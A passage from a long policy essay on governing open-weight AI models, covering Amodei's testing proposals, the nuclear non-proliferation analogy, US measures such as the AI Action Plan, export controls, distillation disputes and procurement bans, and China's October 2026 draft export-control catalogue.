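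His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open models from any country may be riskier than closed ones on both counts, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He still opposes banning American businesses from using them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

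He asks instead for three measures:

- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale, which he says lets Chinese companies get within months of the American frontier;
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The tests would have to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might agree to some cooperation, since it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

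He accepts much of the industry letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejects its assurances that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence takes years even when it goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. He wants tests to settle such questions.

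Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory tests. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but if an open model is still dangerous after its safeguards are removed, the developer may have no remedy except to keep the weights private. If the tests have consequences, they could therefore block particular releases, even though Amodei opposes a ban on all open models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei does mention new training methods that might make open models safer, which would reduce the conflict.

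### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar case. Their main points, with the costs of copying and running a model added, look like this:

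| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Weights of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | A copy costs almost nothing |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, for training and for running the largest models |
| Civilian use | Power stations can run without bomb-grade material | The same model serves civilian and military users |
| Detection | Moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges is fairly easy to notice | The transfer of a file is hard to notice |
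| Strategic value | Even one old bomb changes a country's position | Value depends on how good the model is |
| Makers | A small number of states | Tens of companies in several countries |

Weights are easy to copy, which makes them harder to control than bombs and makes a single mistake more serious. They are closer to a weapon's design, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare published weights to a bioweapon "cookbook". The comparison fits biology well, because a person with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but it fits hacking less well, because a model that can run commands may carry out the attack itself.

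Hardware is AI's closest equivalent to uranium as a barrier to proliferation, but it excludes far fewer people. The $4 an hour for Llama 2 paid for two chips. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights, so on the same assumptions it would need about 65 of those chips, at roughly $130 an hour, though compressing the weights would lower that. A teenager with a laptop couldn't afford this, but a successful ransomware gang could. Attackers can also rent chips by the hour, which they can't do with a uranium enrichment plant. They may not need many hours, since finding one critical flaw can be enough. The cost still limits how many attacks a group can run at once, and the cloud company renting out the chips might notice the attacks.

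Training, by contrast, takes so many chips that few companies can do it. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. An agency could plausibly monitor the places where developers train frontier models, as inspectors monitor enrichment plants. The nuclear comparison holds for training, although AI Frontiers warns that smugglers already get around chip controls, other countries will learn to make good chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

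Civilian uses make AI harder to control in the way nuclear technology is controlled. A treaty can let a country have nuclear power while forbidding it to enrich uranium to bomb grade, because only a bomb-maker needs that step. No such step separates a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, so withholding a model denies it to many more innocent users. Hendrycks and colleagues try to distinguish between users instead. Their approach requires a closed service, which can check a virologist's identity and then give that person access to abilities that others do not get.

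The purpose of delay also differs. A bomb design from 1945 is still dangerous, but a model's hacking skills become less useful as defenders repair the flaws it can find, so a few months' delay might be worthwhile. Commey says that selected defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. A delay of a few months would achieve much less for a pathogen.

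Rival states also share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because it did not want anyone else to have it. Amodei's hope that China will cooperate on biological risks relies on the same shared interest. But Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so any agreement between states would have to bind companies that are not party to it.

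### Interests, precedents and power

Anthropic sells closed models, and critics suspect that its warnings protect its business. In September 2026, after Amodei published an article calling a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger, Chinese state media attributed his views to commercial and competitive concerns (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, written by the *Global Times* and published by People's Daily Online). The suspicion is reasonable, since a test that is harder for open models to pass would help Anthropic.

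But the argument did not begin with Anthropic. Seger wrote the 2023 paper mostly with people at universities and research institutes. Commercial interests also don't predict who takes which side. Google and OpenAI sell closed models too, and both signed the industry letter. Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights, sells the chips that people need to run them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) raises the question of whether the companies' support for openness is genuine. Motives are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show whether a released model helps someone make a weapon.

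A more serious objection is that the same argument would also justify restricting other kinds of software and information. Kapoor and Narayanan give several precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, a senator proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of odd inputs, have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, and they became mainly a tool for defenders.

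Supporters of treating released weights as proliferation reply that their argument applies only where the harm is extreme and the defence is slow. A fuzzer finds a software flaw but leaves the break-in to its user, and no software update protects people from a new biological virus. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may favour attackers for a time, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They doubt that restrictions can last and would prefer that governments strengthen those systems and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but governments could do this while also restricting access.

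Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restriction to say exactly where they would set the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the ability of an expert virologist, but that standard is hard to apply. On the laboratory test that OpenAI used in 2025, the best models already scored close to experts, yet nobody concluded that they could replace a virologist. Whoever chooses the test largely decides which models a developer may publish.

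Restrictions in one country may also achieve little if an equivalent model is available from another, as Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in Hall's article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closing models without taking other measures pushes users towards sources that governments can see even less well. This is a strong objection to an American rule that China ignores, but it weakens if both countries keep the rule.

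Alexander accepts most of the premises but would still wait, mainly because he thinks a campaign for restrictions now would use up the safety movement's political capital and fail anyway. He expects the first harm from open models to be limited, perhaps a costly wave of hacking, and governments to act quickly afterward. He thinks AI would probably make even a bioterrorist twice as effective before making one a thousand times as effective. He admits a weakness in this reasoning: attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so nobody may attempt one while the models are still weak enough for it to serve as a warning. A quick ban would also leave attackers with the model they already had.

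Alexander also concedes to supporters of open weights that if a few companies control the most powerful AI, everyone else must accept their terms, and that only open weights let a user own a model outright. Stoica is also uneasy about leaving the strongest systems to a few firms. Those who would withhold the most dangerous models can reply that a download lets people use a model but doesn't give them the means to build its successor, so the companies with the most chips stay ahead anyway. That limits what openness can achieve, but it does not protect users from the companies. Seger and colleagues proposed democratic oversight of the developers instead. A law can change who controls a closed model, unless the companies have by then become too powerful for the legislature to overrule.

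## The American case for open weights, and how far US policy follows it

No US federal law has ever required developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Since 2023, the government has studied whether to restrict open release, decided to wait, and then begun to encourage it. It has also grown more hostile to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

### From watching open models to encouraging them

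President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of both open and closed models to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No open model reached that threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, the biggest American open model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The order also required the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights.

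The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published that study in July 2024. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and ordinary tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor open models by collecting evidence, deciding what signs of danger would call for action, and keeping the ability to act. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, describes the study as far more positive about open models than the order, though NTIA had little power to set policy.

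In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model above the 10^26 threshold. The rule exempted published weights, and also any closed model weaker than the best published one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. Officials intended that result because they judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks. The Trump administration, which had already revoked the 2023 order, rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025. This made no difference to developers of open models, because the rule would not have applied to them.

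### What the Action Plan promised

The tone changed on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan with a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The section gives three practical reasons. Startups can build on open models without depending on a supplier, businesses and governments can use them on data they may not send outside the organisation, and academics need the weights for their experiments. It also gives a political reason, that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The White House therefore wanted leading open models "founded on American values", but left developers to decide whether to release their models.

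FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) counts five measures:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource;
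- build a permanent organisation to run that programme;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development;
- have NTIA bring companies together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

None of these pays anyone to build a frontier open model. Lambert, who wants the United States to have its own DeepSeek, said this matters because a laboratory that needs a thousand chips at a good price usually has to commit for two or three years, and a public pool of chips shared among all universities leaves too few in any one place to train a strong model. FedScoop noted that the White House also did not ask federal agencies to use open models, although the president of Mozilla had argued that government purchasing could give open-source software a market.

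The government has carried out parts of the plan. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation put $75 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. A month later the foundation invited bids to run a permanent centre for the research resource. CAISI, the government's testing body, has evaluated Chinese models, which was also part of the plan. Other parts have moved slowly. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House science office had yet to deliver an AI plan, probably the research strategy. The list in that title names 15 technologies as critical to national security but does not include open-weight AI.

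In September, Congress also advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans were still urging Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

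Private investors have done much more. Nvidia has invested about $800 million, more than ten times the foundation's grant, in one startup, Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026 (Zhou, 2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for any one query. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, a joint investigation by two House committees still found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Amazon published Ergo eleven days later.

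The administration has helped American open models most by exempting them from government testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which the government can get access to certain models for testing up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed the leading AI companies a framework for these tests. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open models, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). The tests are voluntary, though executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. Outsiders cannot check the exact terms because the White House had not published the framework as of September, according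 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

For anyone worried about proliferation, the exemption is backwards, because the government tests models that developers can still correct after release and skips those that nobody can recall. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do. The exemption is easier to defend while American open models trail closed ones, because the government will usually have already tested a stronger model. But an open model may soon lack the safeguards and developer monitoring that a tested closed model still has.

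### The companies' argument, and what they stand to gain

The fullest American argument for openness is the industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia and the other signatories begin with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet and many military systems. They want AI to develop in the same way, and judge American leadership by how widely the country uses AI rather than by who has the best model.

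The signatories' economic case is that many companies can build on one open model without paying to train their own. Those companies then compete on price and quality, as do the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. A business can run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems. It can also keep its data and change suppliers. They expect companies to accumulate knowledge in the models they adapt, and want each company to own that knowledge.

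On safety, they admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 that month is good evidence for the first point. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Hugging Face's staff used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and did in hours what would usually take days. A closed model might have worked equally well, though, if its developer had been able to verify that Hugging Face's staff were defenders and relax the safeguards for them.

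Seger and colleagues pointed out that faults in weights are hard to find and that many users never install a fix, which weakens the comparison with open-source software.

The signatories also argue that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", open to breaches and misuse that outsiders cannot see. Six weeks earlier, a single government order had led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer worldwide, which gives their argument a different kind of support.

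The letter does not mention China, although talk of banning Chinese models had prompted it. The argument about competition with China appears in the Action Plan and in policy analysts' writing. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model and will adapt an open one. It argues that if American companies stopped releasing weights, China would not slow down, and more of the world would build on Chinese models. Chinese models already lead in downloads, which supports this argument. But the argument holds only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing models that people want.

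Like Nvidia, most signatories have money at stake. Together AI, Fireworks AI and CoreWeave, for example, earn money by running open models or renting out the hardware for them. DoorDash, also a signatory, was one of three companies that the House committees had been questioning since April about their use of Chinese models.

According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, 179 startups signed a second letter on 22 July, warning that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models and could lose them under a ban. Startups have reason to exaggerate that danger, but the figure fits the Hugging Face data on how many American models are adaptations of Chinese ones.

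OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic refused, and Amodei explained why. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because investors will not fund frontier models if others give similar ones away. He thought that in the end only the state would provide AI, which he called "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models. So far the evidence is against Ball. Chinese open models have sold at a fraction of American prices for well over a year, and investment in American frontier models has kept growing. He may still prove right if the open models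 come close enough to the frontier ones.

### The threats of July 2026 and the distillation dispute

The threats against Chinese developers came in the same week as the letters. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models secretly and on a large scale, and called this theft of American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot be sent controlled American goods or technology without a licence.

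At the time, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add Chinese AI companies to the list. By mid-October it had added none over distillation, according to Zhou. On 20 November the House committees were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect American models' answers. Anthropic reported in October that distillers had targeted Claude on an industrial scale to get its reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. The company stopped users from editing past conversations to extract this reasoning, limited or banned suspicious accounts, and began charging for some malicious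 requests. Zhou reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and estimated that its measures cut the amount of reasoning anyone could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

It is much less clear how much of Chinese models' quality comes from distillation. The House committees attribute "much" of China's apparent progress to it. Ball doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance, and his doubt counts for more than a neutral observer's because OpenAI would gain from a crackdown. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect, and that it is shrinking as training methods change. A developer can use another model's answers to teach its own model to reason or write code, but it still has to design and train a model of K3's size that can learn from them.

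Anthropic's defences might eventually help test whether distillation explains most of China's progress. If it does, the capability gap should widen in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used for this test because it came out the same month as the defences, so Moonshot must have done most of the training earlier. Even a wider gap would be hard to interpret. Anthropic itself warned that distillers would move to less protected American services, and the United States tightened its chip controls in November, so either the defences or the chip controls could have caused a slowdown.

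The industry letter describes distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and asks the government to pursue only unlawful extraction, through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested that the government has less need to intervene in open models if companies can protect themselves. Under either approach, companies that use Moonshot's Chinese models would not face consequences for how Moonshot made them.

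Distillation has little to do with whether a developer publishes the resulting model. Alibaba could distil Claude to build either the closed Qwen4-Max or an open model. Publishing the model increases the commercial harm, because the American company then competes with a free copy of some of its own work.

### What US law can and cannot reach

The government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act against a closed American model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, abroad or in the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The directive's legal basis was also unclear, according to Khawam,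 because customers who use a model on Anthropic's servers never receive the weights, so their use may not count as an export. The government lifted the order within weeks, which left the question unsettled.

A directive of that kind would achieve very little against an open model that people had already downloaded. The government also has less legal power over open models, because US export regulations do not cover information and software that anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department therefore has no ordinary way to require a licence for published weights. It would probably have to change the regulations before it could stop an American company from publishing weights, and the company could then argue in court that publishing a file is a form of speech. Another article in Just Security argues that a licence requirement would force developers to check who each user is, which would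 end open release, and that it would do little about misuse inside the United States.

Chinese weights are even harder to restrict under US export law, which governs what leaves the United States. Moonshot publishes from China, and Americans import the file. Placing a company on the Entity List makes it harder for that company to buy American chips and software, but doesn't stop it from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used the company's GLM-5.2 that July.

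Two other powers go further. Treasury sanctions could forbid Americans to do any business with Moonshot, which would end paid access and make cloud companies wary of offering its models. They might not cover a free download, since the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials" and no court has decided whether weights qualify. The Commerce Department can also ban technology from a foreign adversary on security grounds, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That ban was effective because antivirus software is of little use without constant updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them.

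Either power would mostly bind legitimate businesses, which, as Amodei pointed out, are unlikely to be the attackers. A ban could therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and protect companies from flaws hidden in Chinese models, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points. The obvious one is hardware, because a developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train the next model. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* on a new rule aimed at a gap in the chip controls, which had let Chinese developers use restricted chips in data centres outside China without importing any. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026)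 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. China can still buy the previous generation, the H200, case by case.

These controls may delay future Chinese models, both open and closed, but models already published will remain available. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its rivals access to AI. They also reject the idea that it must forgo domestic AI rules because China will have none.

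### Bans on government use

Congress has gone furthest in restricting what the government may buy, where its power is clearest. The defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon, with some waivers, from using AI from DeepSeek, its backer the investment firm High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The act defines the banned AI by who developed it (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). It also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

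Two proposals from 2026 would also affect American products. The Senate's version of the next defence act names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and also covers "derivative models", which are made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training on its outputs. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese models and any software that relies on them from the whole federal government. It makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

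A California startup that fine-tunes Qwen could then lose its federal customers, even if it runs the model entirely on American servers. Zhou expects some contractors to drop Chinese models as a precaution. Enforcement would be difficult because a renamed model may contain no sign of its origin. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

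This is how the main measures stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | American open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Policy since July 2025 | Encouraged | Tests for censorship and Party talking points | Interconnects |
| Pre-release testing framework | Finished in August 2026, unpublished when last reported | Exempt | Not covered | Ramkumar; CBS News |
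| 2026 defence act | Law | Not targeted | Barred from the Pentagon, with waivers | Congressional Research Service |
| Next defence act, Senate version | Final text due within days | Barred from the Pentagon if derived from a listed Chinese model | Models from ten named developers barred from the Pentagon | Zhou; Faisal |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in October 2026 | Barred from federal use if built on a Chinese model | Barred from federal use | Zhou |
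| Listing or sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July 2026, not used by mid-October | Not targeted | Developers at risk | Uren; Zhou |

No measure in the table stops a private American company from using a Chinese model in its ordinary business.

### Open release or Chinese origin

Most of these measures depend on where a model comes from. Washington encourages American companies to publish weights and exempts the released models from testing, while it threatens Chinese companies that do the same. The Pentagon ban would cover DeepSeek even if the company had never published anything. The House committees' first group of recommendations, titled "Build the American Alternative", includes an American open-weight initiative, which suggests that the committees do not see open release itself as the danger. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026),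 the investigators wanted to know whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models from home and cheap, capable ones from China.

The two committee chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect the same pattern with AI. They note that some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Chinese legal scholars make almost the same argument about American closed models. Both groups fear a foreign supplier with power over its customers. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because if a company had already downloaded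 Kimi K3, Beijing could withhold only the next version.

There is also evidence that American officials object to open release itself. The chairmen complain that Chinese developers are making "increasingly powerful cyber capabilities freely available". They cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The chairmen add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Their complaint would apply equally to an American open model of the same strength. The June directive is further evidence, because it shows that the administration will restrict even an American model if it thinks the model is powerful enough.

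Some objections apply only to models that are both open and Chinese. The chairmen worry that a business may use a Chinese model without knowing it, because someone has downloaded the weights, adapted them and sold the result under another name. This could not easily happen with a closed Chinese service, and it would not trouble Congress if the model were American. Openness partly addresses another of the chairmen's fears, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends no data to China. Openness helps less with hidden flaws, which ordinary tests may miss.

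A model's country of origin therefore explains nearly everything Washington has done about open weights, and the danger of release appears mainly in the reasons officials give. This may be because no American company has yet forced a decision about that danger. The strongest American open model, Ergo, is still well behind Claude Fable 5.2. If a company announced that it would publish a model as good at hacking as Fable, the Action Plan would leave the decision to the company and the August framework would not require a test. The June directive suggests the Commerce Department might step in anyway, but it would have to do so before the weights were uploaded.

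## China's own limits on open release

In October 2026, China's ministries began creating a way to stop developers before they publish model weights. American law gives the Commerce Department no ordinary way to do this. Developers of the strongest Chinese models must now register certain transfers of technology abroad with the government, and a draft rule would require them to get a licence before publishing new weights. The registrations publicly known so far were completed within a week.

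### From listing risks to sorting models

China's national cybersecurity standards committee described the dangers of open models before any ministry drafted limits on them. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary guidance that lists the risks of AI and suggests responses. In version 1.0, from September 2024, the committee mostly treated open source as helpful, and recommended sharing technology on open-source terms as one way to keep China's AI supply chain secure. The closest it came to a warning about open source was that a flaw in an underlying model spreads to all the applications built on it. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee added a brief form of the Western proliferation argument, warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

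Chinese legal scholars have gone further and suggested which models developers should not publish. They propose *fenji guanli* (分级管理), or tiered governance, in which the state treats models differently according to how sensitive they are. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University set out three tiers at the Supreme People's Court roundtable of May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only in a limited way under strict control.

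Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state social science grant, proposes a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons entry is close to the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues want, but the vulnerabilities entry is much broader. Finding software flaws is now an ordinary skill for strong coding models, so Huang's rule, read literally, would probably bar most of China's recent flagship releases.

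Both proposals come from scholars, and the state has adopted neither. A court's roundtable does not make policy. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who also favours tiers, led the drafting of a "model law" on AI, but it is an academic text that neither the legislature nor the cabinet requested. Still, by late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to ordinary readers.

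Officials were by then working on something similar. When the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite Reuters. The officials can't have been thinking only about published weights, because ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and leaks and theft threaten technology that a company is trying to keep secret.

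### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministries want to add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit 14 of these and restrict 26.

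Under the AI entries, the ministries would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson. *Global Times*' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also restrict design technology for some advanced AI chips and flash memory.

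For language models, the test depends partly on their training data. The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) reports that the draft prohibits exporting models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's data law, and restricts exporting those trained on "important data", the next most sensitive. Few commercial developers are likely to have trained a public chatbot on core data, so the prohibition probably affects specialised government and military systems more than models like Kimi.

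The other tests are more relevant to open release. According to Nanfengchuang, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities are among the world's best, which the draft defines as a place in the top ten.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the 2 trillion figure. The computing threshold is the one President Biden used in 2023 and again in the diffusion rule. The Chinese ministry says it drew on international practice.

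The ranking test lets the draft cover strong models even if companies build them with fewer parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but Nanfengchuang places it in the global top ten. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion. Rankings also change as new models appear, so a model can leave the restricted class once ten better ones exist. Leaderboards disagree, so which models are restricted depends heavily on whose ranking officials use.

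The draft also restricts agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks by itself. The restriction applies, for example, if an agent can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% of the breakdown correct and 90% of the steps successful. It also applies if at least 60 agents can work together efficiently, or if an agent can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools nine times out of ten. An agent's success rate depends heavily on which tasks the tester sets, so these thresholds are less precise than they look.

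The draft is less clear about general models with dangerous skills. A strong coding model can write malicious code even if its developer never intended that. If officials counted such a model as "malicious code generation" technology, they could forbid its export altogether, and the draft would come close to Huang's negative list. If the entry covers only tools built to generate malicious code, it hardly affects open-weight models.

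### Easier to publish than to sell

The announcement exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the draft would not restrict the circulation of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights are already public. Even without the exemption, the ministries could not have done much about existing copies.

New releases are a different matter. The ministry's spokesperson explained that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would issue more or less as soon as the developer applied. Using a restricted model online would need no licence, because the technology itself never leaves China. The spokesperson's answers give this picture for a restricted model:

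| What the developer does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an online service, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence if the risk is fairly controllable |
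| Installs the model locally abroad in other cases | Export that needs a licence |

Beijing has taken the opposite position from Washington on online access. Washington's June directive to Anthropic treated foreigners' use of a closed model as an export, while the Chinese ministry considers only whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

More strangely, the draft is more lenient towards open release than towards private transfers. A Chinese company installing an unpublished restricted model in one foreign bank's data centre would need an ordinary licence, while a company releasing the same weights to the whole world would get a licence automatically. If the aim were to keep dangerous models from dangerous people, the bank would be the safer case, since officials would at least know who had the weights. The rule makes more sense as a way to supervise private deals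 with foreigners while leaving the open-source policy in place.

The draft is structured much like Chen's three tiers, and the ministry even describes its licensing in terms of tiers and classes, but the draft's middle tier is much less strict. Chen wanted a security assessment before anyone published a frontier model, whereas the ministry does not mention an assessment in its explanation of the automatic licence.

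Even so, the draft would give the ministries a power that the US government lacks. It treats publication as an export, though one that is easy to license, so a developer would have to go to the government before the upload, the only point when a refusal could work. The ministries could stop a particular kind of release by removing it from the automatic licensing category.

The draft also makes membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization more valuable. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. For example, a member might more easily get a restricted model that no company has published. The promise is vague, and the ministry has not explained how a member would claim it.

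### The duty to register

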